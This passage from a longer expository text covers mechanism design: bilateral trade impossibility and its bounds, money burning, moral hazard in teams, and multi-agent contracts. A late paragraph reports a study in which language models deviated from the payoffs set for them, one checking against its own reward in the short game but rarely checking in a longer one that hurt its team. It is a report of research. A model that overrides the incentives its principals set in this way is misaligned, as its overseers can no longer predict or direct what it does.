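Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no other payments solve the problem. Vickrey had already found a similar conflict for mechanisms in which honesty is a dominant strategy. Myerson and Satterthwaite use weaker conditions, requiring only that honesty is best on average (BIC) and that each trader, knowing their own value, expects not to lose by joining. Suppose that the two values are independent and lie in overlapping intervals, and that every value in each interval is possible. Then no mechanism that meets these conditions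 always trades when b is higher than s, unless an outsider adds money. By the revelation principle, this is true of every form of bargaining.

In the example with values between 0 and 1, a buyer with value 0.51 can always claim 0.50, pay the same as a buyer with value 0.50, and gain 0.01 more whenever they get the item. For buyers to be honest, their expected gain must therefore rise with their value at a rate equal to their chance of getting the item. With efficient trade, a buyer with value b gets the item with probability b, so they must expect to gain at least b²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. Similarly, a seller with value s must expect to gain at least (1 − s)²/2, which also averages 1/6. The traders must therefore receive 1/3 between them, but trade creates only 1/6, so someone has to add the other 1/6, which is what VCG costs.

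The general test for a trading rule uses the distributions of the two values. Let F_B(b) be the probability that the buyer's value is at most b, let f_B(b) be its density, and define F_S and f_S in the same way for the seller. Let x(s, b) be the probability of trade when the values are s and b. The rule can pay for itself only if

E[(b − (1 − F_B(b))/f_B(b) − s − F_S(s)/f_S(s)) · x(s, b)] ≥ 0,

where E is the average over both values. The two fractions measure the gains that the coordinator must leave to the traders to keep them honest. If a rule passes this test, and buyers with higher values and sellers with lower values never trade less often, then suitable payments exist.

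When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fractions are 1 − b and s, and the test becomes

E[(2(b − s) − 1) · x(s, b)] ≥ 0.

For the efficient rule, the average gain is 1/6 and the probability of trade is 1/2, so the left side is 2/6 − 1/2 = −1/6. Equivalently, the traders' values must differ by at least 1/2 on average when they trade, but under this rule they differ by only 1/3.

When the ranges overlap less, the subsidy is a smaller share of the gain from trade. If the buyer's value lies between 0.5 and 1.5 instead, the first-best gain is about 0.52 and the smallest subsidy is about 0.27, or about half of the gain rather than all of it. If every buyer's value is higher than every seller's, any price between the two ranges works without a subsidy.

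The theorem also applies only when values are spread over their whole ranges. In one of Myerson and Satterthwaite's examples, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. If both are offered a price of 2, they trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. This stops working if there is even a small chance of values in between.

### The best rule that pays for itself

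Since the coordinator can't achieve efficient trade, it can look for the second-best rule. Let d = b − s. In the even-spread example, a trade with difference d adds 2d − 1 to the budget, so trades with d above 1/2 add money and those with d below 1/2 use it. Among the trades that use money, those with a larger d produce a larger gain and use less money. The best rule is therefore to trade whenever d is at least some cutoff k, with k as low as the budget allows.

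Differences between 0 and 1 have density 1 − d, so the budget is

∫ₖ¹ (2d − 1)(1 − d) dd = (1 − k)²/2 − 2(1 − k)³/3.

This is zero when 1 − k = 3/4, so the coordinator should arrange a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The average gain is

∫ d(1 − d) dd from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64,

or about 0.141. That is 84% of the first-best gain of 1/6, even though the traders now make a deal only 28% of the time instead of 50%. The trades that the rule gives up are the least valuable ones.

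A simple game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied reaches this result without a coordinator having to calculate anything. Both traders name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, the seller asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2b/3 + 1/12. If s is 0.5 and b is 0.8, the seller asks for 0.583, the buyer offers 0.617 and they trade at 0.60. If b is 0.7, the buyer offers only 0.55 and there is no trade, although trading would have gained them 0.2 in total. Trade happens exactly when b is at least 1/4 above s, so no other bargaining procedure does better on average.

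Traders do worse when the coordinator tries to make a profit. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a profit-maximising broker arranges a trade only when the buyer's value b exceeds the seller's value s by at least 1/2, paying the seller b − 1/2 and charging the buyer s + 1/2. The average gain from trade falls to 1/12, half of the first-best, and the broker keeps 1/24 of it as profit.

### Traders who sign up in advance

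The theorem assumes that traders already know their values when they decide whether to join. If they can commit to joining before they learn their values, efficient trade is possible with a balanced budget. Kenneth Arrow showed how in the 1970s, as did d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*.

Under VCG, a player pays for the effect of its report on the others, given what they reported. Under the expected-externality mechanism of Arrow and of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, it pays for the average effect, calculated from the distribution of the others' types, so its payment depends only on its own report. The coordinator can therefore give the money to the other players without changing their incentives, because their reports don't affect how much they receive.

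In the example, a buyer who reports b takes the item from sellers whose values are below b. This happens with probability b, and those sellers' values average b/2, so the buyer pays b²/2. A seller who reports s keeps the item from buyers with values below s, and pays s²/2. Each payment goes to the other trader, and the buyer also pays 1/4 so that both expect to gain the same amount. The buyer's net payment is

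1/4 + b²/2 − s²/2,

whether or not the item changes hands. A buyer with value v who reports r expects v·r − r²/2, before the parts of the payment that do not depend on r. This is highest at r = v, so honesty is best if the seller is honest.

Each trader expects to gain 1/12 before learning their value. But a buyer who already knows their value is 0.2 expects to lose about 0.06, because they will probably pay without getting anything. Buyers with values below about 0.41 and sellers with values above about 0.59 would refuse to join. The scheme therefore suits business partners who sign a long-term contract, but not strangers who meet when one of them already wants to sell.

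Traders who sign in advance can even have honesty as a dominant strategy. The coordinator runs VCG and adds two charges, which apply even when there is no trade. The buyer pays 1/2 − s if s is below 1/2, and the seller pays b − 1/2 if b is above 1/2. Neither trader can influence their own charge. The charges together always cover the subsidy of b − s. Each averages 1/8, less than the 1/6 that each trader expects to gain from VCG, so both would sign. According to *The fiscal limits of efficient trade* (2026), such a scheme is possible exactly when twice the expected gain from trade is at least the gain per pair in a very large market of such traders. In the example, these amounts are 1/3 and 1/4.

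### Traders who might be on either side

Whether a scheme can pay for itself also depends on who owns the asset at the start. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners who jointly own an asset can divide it efficiently without a subsidy, even if each already knows their own value for it. Suppose two people own equal shares of a business, and its value to each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each reports a value r and pays the other r²/2, and whoever reports more gets the whole business.

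A partner with value v expects to gain (v − 1/2)²/2 + 1/24 compared with keeping half. This is positive for every v, so every partner joins. A seller always wants to exaggerate their value and a buyer to understate it, but a partner with a middling value doesn't know whether they will buy or sell, so smaller payments are enough to make honesty worthwhile. Similarly, *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) reports that when two people negotiate over two similar assets, efficient trade can be possible if both own some of the assets but not if one owns everything.

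The theorem also depends on quasilinear utility. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia show that two parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if the value they place on money changes enough with their wealth. They argue that realistic levels of risk aversion can be enough. This makes the theorem less worrying for large purchases, such as houses, than for small ones, where people treat every dollar about the same.

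### Giving up some trades

With many buyers and sellers, the coordinator can avoid a subsidy by giving up a single trade. Preston McAfee's 1992 double auction makes honesty a dominant strategy, and nobody loses by joining. Suppose four buyers value an item at 10, 8, 6 and 3, and four sellers with one item each value theirs at 1, 3, 5 and 12. The efficient outcome is three trades, with a total gain of 9 + 5 + 1 = 15.

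The coordinator first considers a price halfway between the values of the best buyer and seller left out, which is (3 + 12)/2 = 7.50. If all three pairs would accept that price, they trade at it. Here the third buyer would not, so the coordinator drops the third pair and uses their values as prices. The first two buyers pay 6 each and the first two sellers receive 5 each. The total gain is 14 and the coordinator keeps 2.

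No trader can improve their own price by lying, because the price is set by the values of people who don't trade. The auction gives up at most the least valuable trade, so it loses at most a third of the total gain when there are three efficient trades, and at most 1% when there are a hundred. With one buyer and one seller, no trade ever takes place.

Large markets reduce the problem even without this auction. According to *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, several economists have shown that trade becomes almost fully efficient as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. For public goods, however, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that voluntary contributions become less efficient in larger groups, because each person's report is less likely to affect the decision.

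### Refunding the surplus

When VCG collects money, the coordinator can return most of it, but perhaps not all. Green and Laffont proved that if players can have a wide enough range of values, no mechanism makes honesty a dominant strategy, always chooses the efficient outcome and has payments that sum to zero.

In the telescope auction, the groups' values are 10, 7 and 4, and group A pays 7. Under a method that Martin Bailey proposed in 1997, each of the n players receives 1/n of what the auction would have raised without that player. The night would have sold for 4 without A, 4 without B and 7 without C. The refunds are therefore 4/3, 4/3 and 7/3, or 5 in total, and the coordinator keeps 2. Honesty is still a dominant strategy because a group's own bid doesn't affect its refund. For one item, the coordinator keeps 2/n times the difference between the second- and third-highest values, so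 this amount shrinks as more players join.

*Almost Budget Balanced Mechanisms with Scalar Bids* (2016) applies refunds to a good that the coordinator can divide in any proportions, such as network capacity, when each player sends only one number.

A coordinator that must return all the money it collects has to accept a less efficient outcome. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) credits Green and Laffont with early work on this tradeoff. Under one balanced rule, the coordinator picks a group at random, runs a second-price auction among the others and gives the payment to the group left out. If it leaves out A, B wins and pays A 4. If it leaves out B, A wins and pays B 4, and if it leaves out C, A wins and pays C 7. Payments always sum to zero and honesty is a dominant strategy, but welfare averages 9 instead of 10.

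None of these refunds help with one buyer and one seller, because there VCG has a deficit rather than a surplus.

### How much of the gain can be lost?

The second-best rule keeps 84% of the first-best gain in the even-spread example, but it can keep less under other distributions. Earlier proofs showed only that its worst-case share is between 31.7% and 73.6%. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, June 2026) proved that the rule always keeps at least half of the first-best gain, provided the two distributions are independent and that gain is finite, and that no higher guarantee is possible.

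In the worst case, the seller usually values the item at nearly 1 and the buyer at nearly 0, so trade is rarely worthwhile. There is a small chance that the seller's value is exactly 0, and an equal chance that the buyer's is exactly 1. The scheme takes in money only from trades in which both traders have these extreme values. The best rule spends that money on trades in which only one trader does, and gives up all trades in which neither does. As the chance of extreme values shrinks and the distributions approach a particular shape, the gain from the lost trades approaches half of the first-best gain.

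To prove that the loss is never larger, Liu and colleagues only need to find, for every price α on a unit of budget, a trading rule whose gain plus α times its budget surplus is at least half of the first-best gain. They build this rule by going through the buyer's possible values from lowest to highest. At each value, they start from the previous value's rule and raise the probability of trade, beginning with the sellers who value the item least, until that buyer value meets the requirement. More trade with low-value buyers means the scheme must give up more money to keep all higher-value buyers honest, so the procedure could run out of sellers, and most of the proof shows that this never happens.

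*Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) extends the guarantee of one half to markets with many buyers and sellers where only some pairs can trade. The guarantee rises to about 72% if the buyer's value has a limited range and a hazard rate that never falls, as in some common distributions such as evenly spread values. The hazard rate is the chance that a value lies just above some level, given that it is at least that level.

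These shares would be much higher if they were measured as shares of welfare, which also counts the seller's value when the seller keeps the item. If the item is worth 9 to the seller and 10 to the buyer, failing to trade loses the whole gain but only a tenth of the welfare. The second-best rule always keeps about 89% of the greatest possible welfare. Shares of the gain are a stricter test, because a coordinator that does nothing scores zero.

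### Random offers

The second-best rule is usually complicated, and the coordinator needs both distributions to work it out. Under the simpler random-offer rule, the coordinator picks the buyer or the seller with equal probability, and that trader names a price for the other to accept or refuse. The traders need to know each other's distribution, but the coordinator doesn't need to know either. In the even-spread example, a seller with value 0.5 asks for 0.75, so a buyer with value 0.7 refuses. The rule's average gain is 1/8, which is 75% of the first-best gain.

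*A Geometric Analysis of Gains from Trade* (Hartline and Wang, 2025) gives a short proof that random offers always keep at least a quarter of the first-best gain. For a buyer with value v, let m be the median value among all sellers with lower values. The possible gain has a part above m and a part below it.

If the buyer offers m, half of these sellers accept and the buyer gains v − m each time. The part of the gain from trade above m is at most v − m for each seller, so the buyer gets at least half of it. If each seller asks for the value of a seller ranked twice as high, so that a seller at the 10th percentile asks for the value at the 20th, a similar calculation shows that the sellers get at least half of the part below m. The traders' best offers earn them at least as much as these offers do. Each side makes the offer half the time, so together they get at least a quarter of the total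 gain from trade.

Researchers have since narrowed the range from both directions. Counterexamples in 2021 disproved the common guess that random offers always keep at least half of the first-best gain. Cai, Gupta and colleagues searched for worse cases in *A New Lower Bound for the Random Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (March 2026). They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model repeatedly edit a program and keeps the versions that score best. The program generated the seller's distribution, and its score was the first-best gain divided by the gain from random offers.

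Cai and colleagues chose a distribution in which the buyer's value is at least m with probability 1/m. Every price then brings in the same average revenue, so a seller with any value above zero asks for the highest price, and few buyers accept. The search for the seller's distribution started from uniform values and arrived at a mixture of power curves, one of them with an exponent that varies like a sine wave. The first-best gain is 1.23, but the gain is only 0.33 when the seller makes the offer and 0.86 when the buyer does. The average of those two gains is 48.2% of the first-best. The team calculated the result with whole numbers to rule out rounding errors.

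*Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Jo, 2026) soon gave a worse case, and *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Shang and Chen, 2026) gave an even worse one. Shang and Chen start with a seller distribution that has a lump of probability at the lowest value, replace the lump with a shrunken copy of the whole distribution, and repeat. Each layer adds to the loss. Meanwhile, *The Power of Simple Mechanisms* (Bei, Wu and Zhou, 2026) raised the guarantee to 1/e, or about 0.37.

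| | Share always kept | Share kept in the worst known case |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | 31.78% | 49.5% |
| Cai and colleagues, March 2026 | | 48.2% |
| Jo, July 2026 | 31.83% | 46.0% |
| Bei and colleagues, September 2026 | 36.8% | |
| Shang and Chen, October 2026 | | 43.7% |

Random offers therefore always achieve at least 1/e (36.8%) of the first-best gain, but in some cases no more than 43.7%. Bei and colleagues show that 1/e is the exact worst-case share for a version of the rule in markets with many traders. The exact worst-case share for one buyer and one seller is still unknown, but it is below the half that the second-best rule guarantees.

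### Dominant strategies and burned money

The person who makes a random offer has to guess the other's value. But suppose the coordinator wants honesty to be a dominant strategy, the buyer's payment must always equal what the seller receives, and neither trader may ever lose. Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson showed in 1987 that the coordinator can then only post a price, possibly chosen at random. The traders trade only if both accept it.

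McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that if the buyer's median value is above the seller's, a posted price p between the two medians achieves at least half of the first-best gain from trade. Each trader accepts p at least half the time, so the other gets at least half of their possible gain at that price. For a buyer with value b and a seller with value s, these two possible gains add up to at least b − s, the full gain from trade.

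Without that condition, a posted price can lose almost all of the gain from trade. Suppose the seller's value is a whole number from 0 to 9 and the buyer's is 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5. Each seller value is 1,000 times more likely than the one below it, and each buyer value is 1,000 times less likely. The ten trades in which the buyer's value is 0.5 above the seller's are then equally likely and produce almost all of the gain. Any price allows at most one of them, so the coordinator gets at most about a tenth of the first-best gain. With a hundred values each, it would get at most about a hundredth.

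The coordinator can charge the buyer more than it pays the seller. Economists call this money burning, because neither trader gets the difference. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) found that this can help the traders a great deal, but only if the coordinator also trades at random.

Suppose the coordinator wants a seller with value 0 to trade with a buyer with value 4, and a seller with value 5 to trade with a buyer with value 9. No single price allows both. If the coordinator always arranged both trades, it would also have to arrange one when the seller's value is 0 and the buyer's is 9. That buyer could claim a value of 4 and so would pay at most 4. The seller could claim a value of 5 and so would receive at least 5, which means the coordinator would lose at least 1.

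Now suppose the coordinator makes each of the two narrow trades with probability 0.9 and the wide trade, between 0 and 9, with certainty. In the wide trade, the buyer pays 4 for the first 0.9 of probability and 9 for the extra 0.1, a total of 4.50. The seller receives 5 for the first 0.9 and 0 for the extra 0.1, also 4.50. The coordinator breaks even, and each narrow trade happens 90% of the time, whereas a random posted price could achieve only 50% for each.

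The coordinator burns money in the narrow trades. If sellers can have any value and only those with a value of 0 trade with the buyer who values the item at 4, the coordinator can't pay these sellers anything, since a seller with a value of 0.01 would then claim 0. The buyer still pays, so the coordinator burns the whole gain from this trade. Babaioff and colleagues extend the idea to long chains of trades, where trades one step wider than the narrowest leave the traders with more than half of the gain. In some cases the traders' gain, even after subtracting the burned money, is larger than under any posted price by an arbitrarily large factor.

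Burning money has no such benefit when honesty only has to be each trader's best choice on average and the traders' values are independent, because the coordinator can then always return the extra money without changing who trades.

Even with burning, no mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy, avoids a deficit and lets the traders refuse can guarantee a fixed share of the first-best gain. In the example above, the wide trade had to happen more often than the narrow ones to cover its cost. The same is true at every further step, so a trade that spans many narrow ones must be much more likely than they are. Babaioff and colleagues construct distributions in which the gain comes from so many narrow trades that making them with any substantial probability would require the widest trades to have a probability above 1. The impossibility holds even if the burned money counts as part of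 the gain.

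## What can a coordinator do when it sees only the joint result of hidden effort?

Even when everyone on a team knows what each member can do and how much effort it takes, the coordinator may see only the finished work and not who did what. Economists call this problem hidden action, or moral hazard. Asking members what they did doesn't help, because one who did nothing can claim to have worked hard. Fines like those in the prisoner's dilemma don't help either, because the coordinator doesn't know whom to fine.

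With a single worker who doesn't mind risk, the coordinator can sell the output to the worker for a fixed fee. The worker then keeps the full value of any extra effort and chooses the efficient amount. Holmström's *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016) lists this among the cases in which hidden effort does no harm. For this to work in a team, each member would need to keep the full value of the same output.

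### Two people who share what they produce

Suppose two members produce an output equal to the sum of their efforts, e₁ + e₂, and effort e costs a member e²/2. The marginal output of effort is 1 and its marginal cost is e, so the efficient effort is 1 each. Output is then 2, each member's cost is 1/2, and the surplus is 1.

If the members split the output equally, each gets only half of what their extra effort produces, so each stops at an effort of 1/2. Output is 1, each member's cost is 1/8, and the surplus is 0.75. Unequal shares give a smaller surplus. With shares α and 1 − α, the efforts are also α and 1 − α, and the surplus, 1 − [α² + (1 − α)²]/2, is highest at α = 1/2.

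The loss grows with the size of the team. If n members share the output equally, each makes an effort of 1/n, and the surplus is 1 − 1/(2n) instead of n/2. For ten people, that is 0.95 instead of 5. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) also finds that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when only joint output is visible, and reports that US employment data fit this result.

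### Why no way of sharing out the output works

Perhaps a cleverer rule could do better, for example by giving one member a bonus at certain levels of output. Let s₁(x) and s₂(x) be the members' shares of output x, with s₁(x) + s₂(x) = x for every x. Suppose both members make the efficient effort of 1. If one of them cuts their effort by ε, output falls from 2 to 2 − ε, and that member saves

1/2 − (1 − ε)²/2 = ε − ε²/2.

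A member who cuts their effort by ε saves ε − ε²/2, and output falls from 2 to 2 − ε. To deter member 1 from doing this, the rule must cut s₁ by at least that saving when output falls. It must also cut s₂ by at least as much, because member 2 could have caused the same fall. The two cuts add up to at least 2ε − ε², but the members lose only ε between them, because they share all the remaining output. Since 2ε − ε² is greater than ε for any ε between 0 and 1, the rule cannot deter both members. For example, a member who cuts their effort by 0.1 saves 0.095, so deterring both members takes a total loss of 0.19, but output falls by only 0.10.

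*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof of Holmström's general theorem. The proof covers teams of any size in which output rises smoothly with each member's effort, each extra unit of effort is no more productive and no less costly than the last, and every member should do some work. The theorem holds even if the sharing rule has jumps or makes members pay each other. But effort must be finely adjustable. If each member could choose only 0 or 1, a slacker under equal shares would save 1/2 in effort cost and lose 1/2 in output share, so equal shares would be just enough to prevent slacking.

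### Withholding the output

The coordinator can solve the problem if it is willing to take money out of the team. Suppose it pays each member 1 if output reaches 2 and otherwise keeps everything. If one member makes an effort of 1, the other gains 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, after the cost of effort, by also making an effort of 1. Less effort would forfeit the payment, and more would add cost without raising it. When each expects the other to make the efficient effort of 1, both therefore do so, and the coordinator never has to keep the output.

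This rule has other equilibria. In one, both members do nothing, because if one does nothing, the other would have to make an effort of 2, at a cost of 2, to earn 1. In another, one member makes an effort of 0.6 and the other 1.4. The second member gains only 0.02 but would earn nothing by doing less.

The threat of punishment is weaker when output also depends on luck. Suppose luck changes output by an amount equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. If both members make full effort, output never falls below 1, so a lower output proves that someone slacked. But a member who cuts their effort by 0.1 saves 0.095 and has only a 5% chance of being caught, so the punishment must be at least 1.90 to deter them. Since a member earns only 1 on average, the members would have to put down deposits. If luck has no lower limit, as with a bell curve, no output is low enough to prove slacking, and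 the coordinator will sometimes punish a team that worked hard.

The coordinator also gains when the team fails, because it keeps all the output. It could secretly offer one member 1.10 to make an effort of 0.99 instead of 1, which would reduce output to 1.99. That member would gain about 0.61 instead of 0.50, the coordinator would gain 0.89, and the other member would lose 0.50. One safeguard is to send the withheld money to someone with no influence over the team.

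A different rule removes the first two weaknesses. The coordinator pays each member the whole output minus a fixed fee of 1, much as Groves payments give each player the total value. Member 1 gets e₁ + e₂ − 1 − e₁²/2, which is highest at e₁ = 1 whatever member 2 does, so efficient effort is a dominant strategy. Good and bad luck cancel out on average. The coordinator breaks even when output is 2. However, it still gains 2 − x when output x is below 2, and members owe it money if output is below 1. The members could also collude to make an effort of 2 each, and the coordinator would then have to pay them a total of 6 for an output of 4.

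These rules assume that members care only about their average income. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, shows that withholding the output does not generally lead to efficient effort when members dislike risk. But their dislike of risk makes a new threat possible, which Rasmusen calls a "massacre" contract. When output is low, the contract punishes all but one randomly chosen member, who collects what the others lose. No money leaves the team, but members work to avoid the gamble.

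### Using other evidence

A coordinator can also look for more evidence about effort. Holmström's informativeness principle holds that an extra signal improves the contract exactly when it carries information about effort that the output does not. For example, an insurer wants customers to lock their doors. Once a break-in happens, the amount stolen does not depend on whether the doors were locked, so the best policy charges the customer a fixed deductible and covers the rest of the loss.

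Comparing teams can also help the coordinator judge hidden effort. If two teams face the same market and both sell poorly, bad luck is a more likely explanation than if only one does. Holmström (1981), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, finds that the only benefit of making agents compete is the information it provides.

### Paying a share of the reward

Computer scientists who work on contracts usually study a coordinator that owns the project and wants the highest profit after paying the workers. They also assume that workers never pay the coordinator, which rules out fees and deposits. In an example from Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, a single worker has three options:

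| | Cost to the worker | Chance of a reward of 1 | Chance of a reward of 7 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some effort | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| High effort | 2 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 |

The best contract pays 3 if the reward is 7 and nothing otherwise. High effort then earns the worker 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, the same as some effort, and a tiny extra payment would break the tie. The coordinator's profit is 6 − 2.5 = 3.5.

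A linear contract pays the worker a fixed share of the reward. The worker needs a share of at least 1/2 to choose high effort, and a share of 1/2 leaves the coordinator a profit of 3. A share of 1/4 is enough to get some effort from the worker and also leaves a profit of 3. In general, when the worker has n options, the coordinator may earn only 1/n of the highest possible profit with the best linear contract.

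Linear contracts are still attractive because the best contract may pay less for a better result, and small errors in the estimated probabilities can change it. Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that a linear contract gives the coordinator the highest guaranteed profit when it knows only some of the worker's options.

### Which members to hire

Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Contracts*, study a project that either succeeds, which is worth 1 to the coordinator, or fails. Each candidate either works, at a cost cᵢ, or doesn't. Let f(S) be the chance of success when the members of team S work. A member who slacks lowers this chance by their marginal contribution mᵢ = f(S) − f(S without i), so the smallest payment for success that keeps them working is cᵢ/mᵢ. The coordinator's profit from team S is then

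g(S) = (1 − Σ cᵢ/mᵢ) · f(S),

where the sum runs over the members of S.

Suppose a success is worth 1 and each of two candidates has an effort cost of 0.25. Either one alone gives a 50% chance of success, and both together give 75%. Hiring one requires a payment of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 on success, which leaves an expected profit of 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. If the coordinator hires both, each adds only 0.25 to the chance of success, so each must receive 0.25/0.25 = 1 on success. The coordinator would then pay out 2 for a success worth 1. Overlapping work raises the required payments because each member can rely on the other's effort.

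Now suppose that neither candidate can achieve anything alone, but both together have a 75% chance of success. Each then needs a payment of only 1/3, and hiring both brings a profit of 0.25. However, neither working is also an equilibrium. This problem doesn't arise when the members' work overlaps, because each member then contributes most when the others slack, so a payment slightly above cᵢ/mᵢ makes working a dominant strategy.

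With 30 candidates, there are more than a billion possible teams. Finding the best one is NP-hard even when contributions simply add up. But Dütting, Ezra, Feldman and Kesselheim found a fast method that guarantees a fixed share of the highest possible profit when a candidate never adds more to a larger team than to a smaller one.

Suppose that no single candidate matters much and that the coordinator knows F, the best team's chance of success. The method works as follows:

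- It gives each candidate a price of ½√(cᵢF) and picks the team with the highest chance of success minus the total price. The best team's payments add up to at most 1 and its members' contributions to at most F, which implies that its total price is at most F/2. The chosen team therefore has a chance of success of at least F/2.
- Every member of the chosen team contributes at least their price, since otherwise dropping them would give a better result.
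- It drops members until the chance of success, f, is between F/64 and F/32. Those who remain contribute no less than before, so mᵢ² is at least 2cᵢf and each payment cᵢ/mᵢ is at most mᵢ/(2f). The contributions add up to at most f, so the payments add up to at most 1/2.

The coordinator keeps at least half of a reward that averages at least F/64, so its average profit is at least F/128. The best team's profit can't exceed F. In practice the coordinator doesn't know F, so the method tries many guesses for it.

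### Recent results

The original guarantee was only about 0.4% of the highest possible profit. Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani (2026), in *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions*, raise it to 30% by also guessing how much the best team gets paid. This assumes that the coordinator can quickly find the best team for any list of prices. If it can only look up the chance of success for one team at a time, the guarantee rises from about 0.16% to 16%. They also show how much depends on the way contributions combine:

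| How contributions combine | What a fast method can guarantee |
|---|---|
| They add up | As close to the highest profit as desired |
| Each role has a limited number of places, and only the best workers in each role count | As close as desired |
| Workers are like cables in a network, where a cable that closes a loop adds nothing | As close as desired, but the time needed rises steeply with precision |
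| Each worker can fill one of several jobs, and the best assignment counts | A fixed share, but not arbitrarily close |
| Any overlapping contributions | A fixed share, but not arbitrarily close |
| Certain mixtures of overlapping and complementary work | At best a share that shrinks exponentially as the number of candidates grows |

The fourth case is hard because removing one worker can cause a chain of reassignments, so a worker's contribution depends on the whole team.

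Members may also have several tasks to choose from, as in *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2024). When contributions overlap, a fast algorithm can still find a contract with an equilibrium that earns at least a fixed share of the highest profit, but the members may settle on a worse equilibrium. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) solves this by rescaling the payments so that every equilibrium earns at least a fixed share of the profit the coordinator originally intended. The guarantee also covers the correlated patterns of play that agents can reach when they learn by trial and error.

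### Contracts for learning agents

In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) added a coordinator to the Coin Game, a standard test of cooperation between learning programs. A red and a blue player move around a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps and collect coins that appear at random. A player gets a reward of 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. The pair does best if each collects only its own colour, but players that learn from their own rewards collect both colours.

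The coordinator was a neural network that recommended a move to each player at every step and set payments that depended on both players' moves. Training rewarded it mainly for a high total score across the players and, to a lesser extent, for low payments. As in k-implementation, the payments also had to make following the recommendation each player's best choice, whatever the other player did. The team then trained new players from scratch with the finished coordinator.

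The new players' total score closely matched that of fully cooperative players, and the payments came to just over 30% of that total. The players followed the advice in about 80–90% of situations, and on average they had almost nothing to gain by ignoring it. The same budget achieved much less when paid out as a constant share of the total score, because this overpaid in some situations and underpaid in others. The coordinator could see every move, so this tests well-aimed payments, not hidden effort.

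Players can also write such contracts themselves. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and Damani, 2024) tests this in simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources.

Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) warn in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* that a coordinator seeking only profit and adapting faster than the workers will cut their share to zero. The workers then have no reason to accept its contracts, and the system collapses.

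*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests the prediction that agents work only if their own share of the result covers their cost. A language model could either take a sure reward of 0.35 or check its partner's task, which cost k and uncovered a danger. The partner was scripted, so the team succeeded exactly when the model checked. Success was worth 1 in total, of which the model received a share α. Checking therefore gave the model a higher net reward only if α was above 0.35 + k.

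GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched to checking at shares that differed from this prediction by an average of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024, respectively, across nine values of k. Claude Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, although it correctly identified which choice had the higher payoff. In its explanations, it sometimes prioritized protecting its partner. But in a longer version, where the agents also had to pass on warnings and act on them, Fable 5 checked in only 5.6% of cases at a cost of 0.15, even though the team would still have done better if both agents had checked.

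## What must the coordinator know about the players in advance?

The contracts for hidden effort work only if the coordinator knows each worker's cost and how much their effort helps. In a second-price auction, by contrast, the coordinator can know nothing about the bidders and still get honest bids. Other mechanisms fall between these two cases:

| What the mechanism offers | What players must believe | What the coordinator must know | Example |
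|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty is a dominant strategy | Nothing about the others | Nothing, unless it wants revenue | Second-price auction |
| Honesty is ex-post truthful | That the others follow their strategies | Nothing about how likely each type is | Rising-price auction |
| Honesty is best on average (BIC) | That the others are honest, and how likely each of their types is | The same probabilities | Winner pays half its report |
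| The right outcome is a Nash equilibrium | Each other's exact types | Which states are possible | Fuel choice for Alice and Bob |

Economists call the shared probabilities in the third row a common prior. They usually assume that it is also common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. For example, *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) assumes that the seller and each bidder judge the other bidders' values in the same way.

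If the prior is wrong, players may stop being honest. In the earlier auction, the higher of two bidders wins and pays half its report, which keeps bidders honest when values are evenly spread between 0 and 1. Suppose high values are more common, so that a rival's value is below v with probability v² instead of v. A bidder with value 0.6 who reports honestly wins 36% of the time and gains 0.30 each time, averaging 0.108. If it reports 0.8, it wins 64% of the time and gains 0.20 each time, averaging 0.128, so it exaggerates.

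### What a known distribution buys

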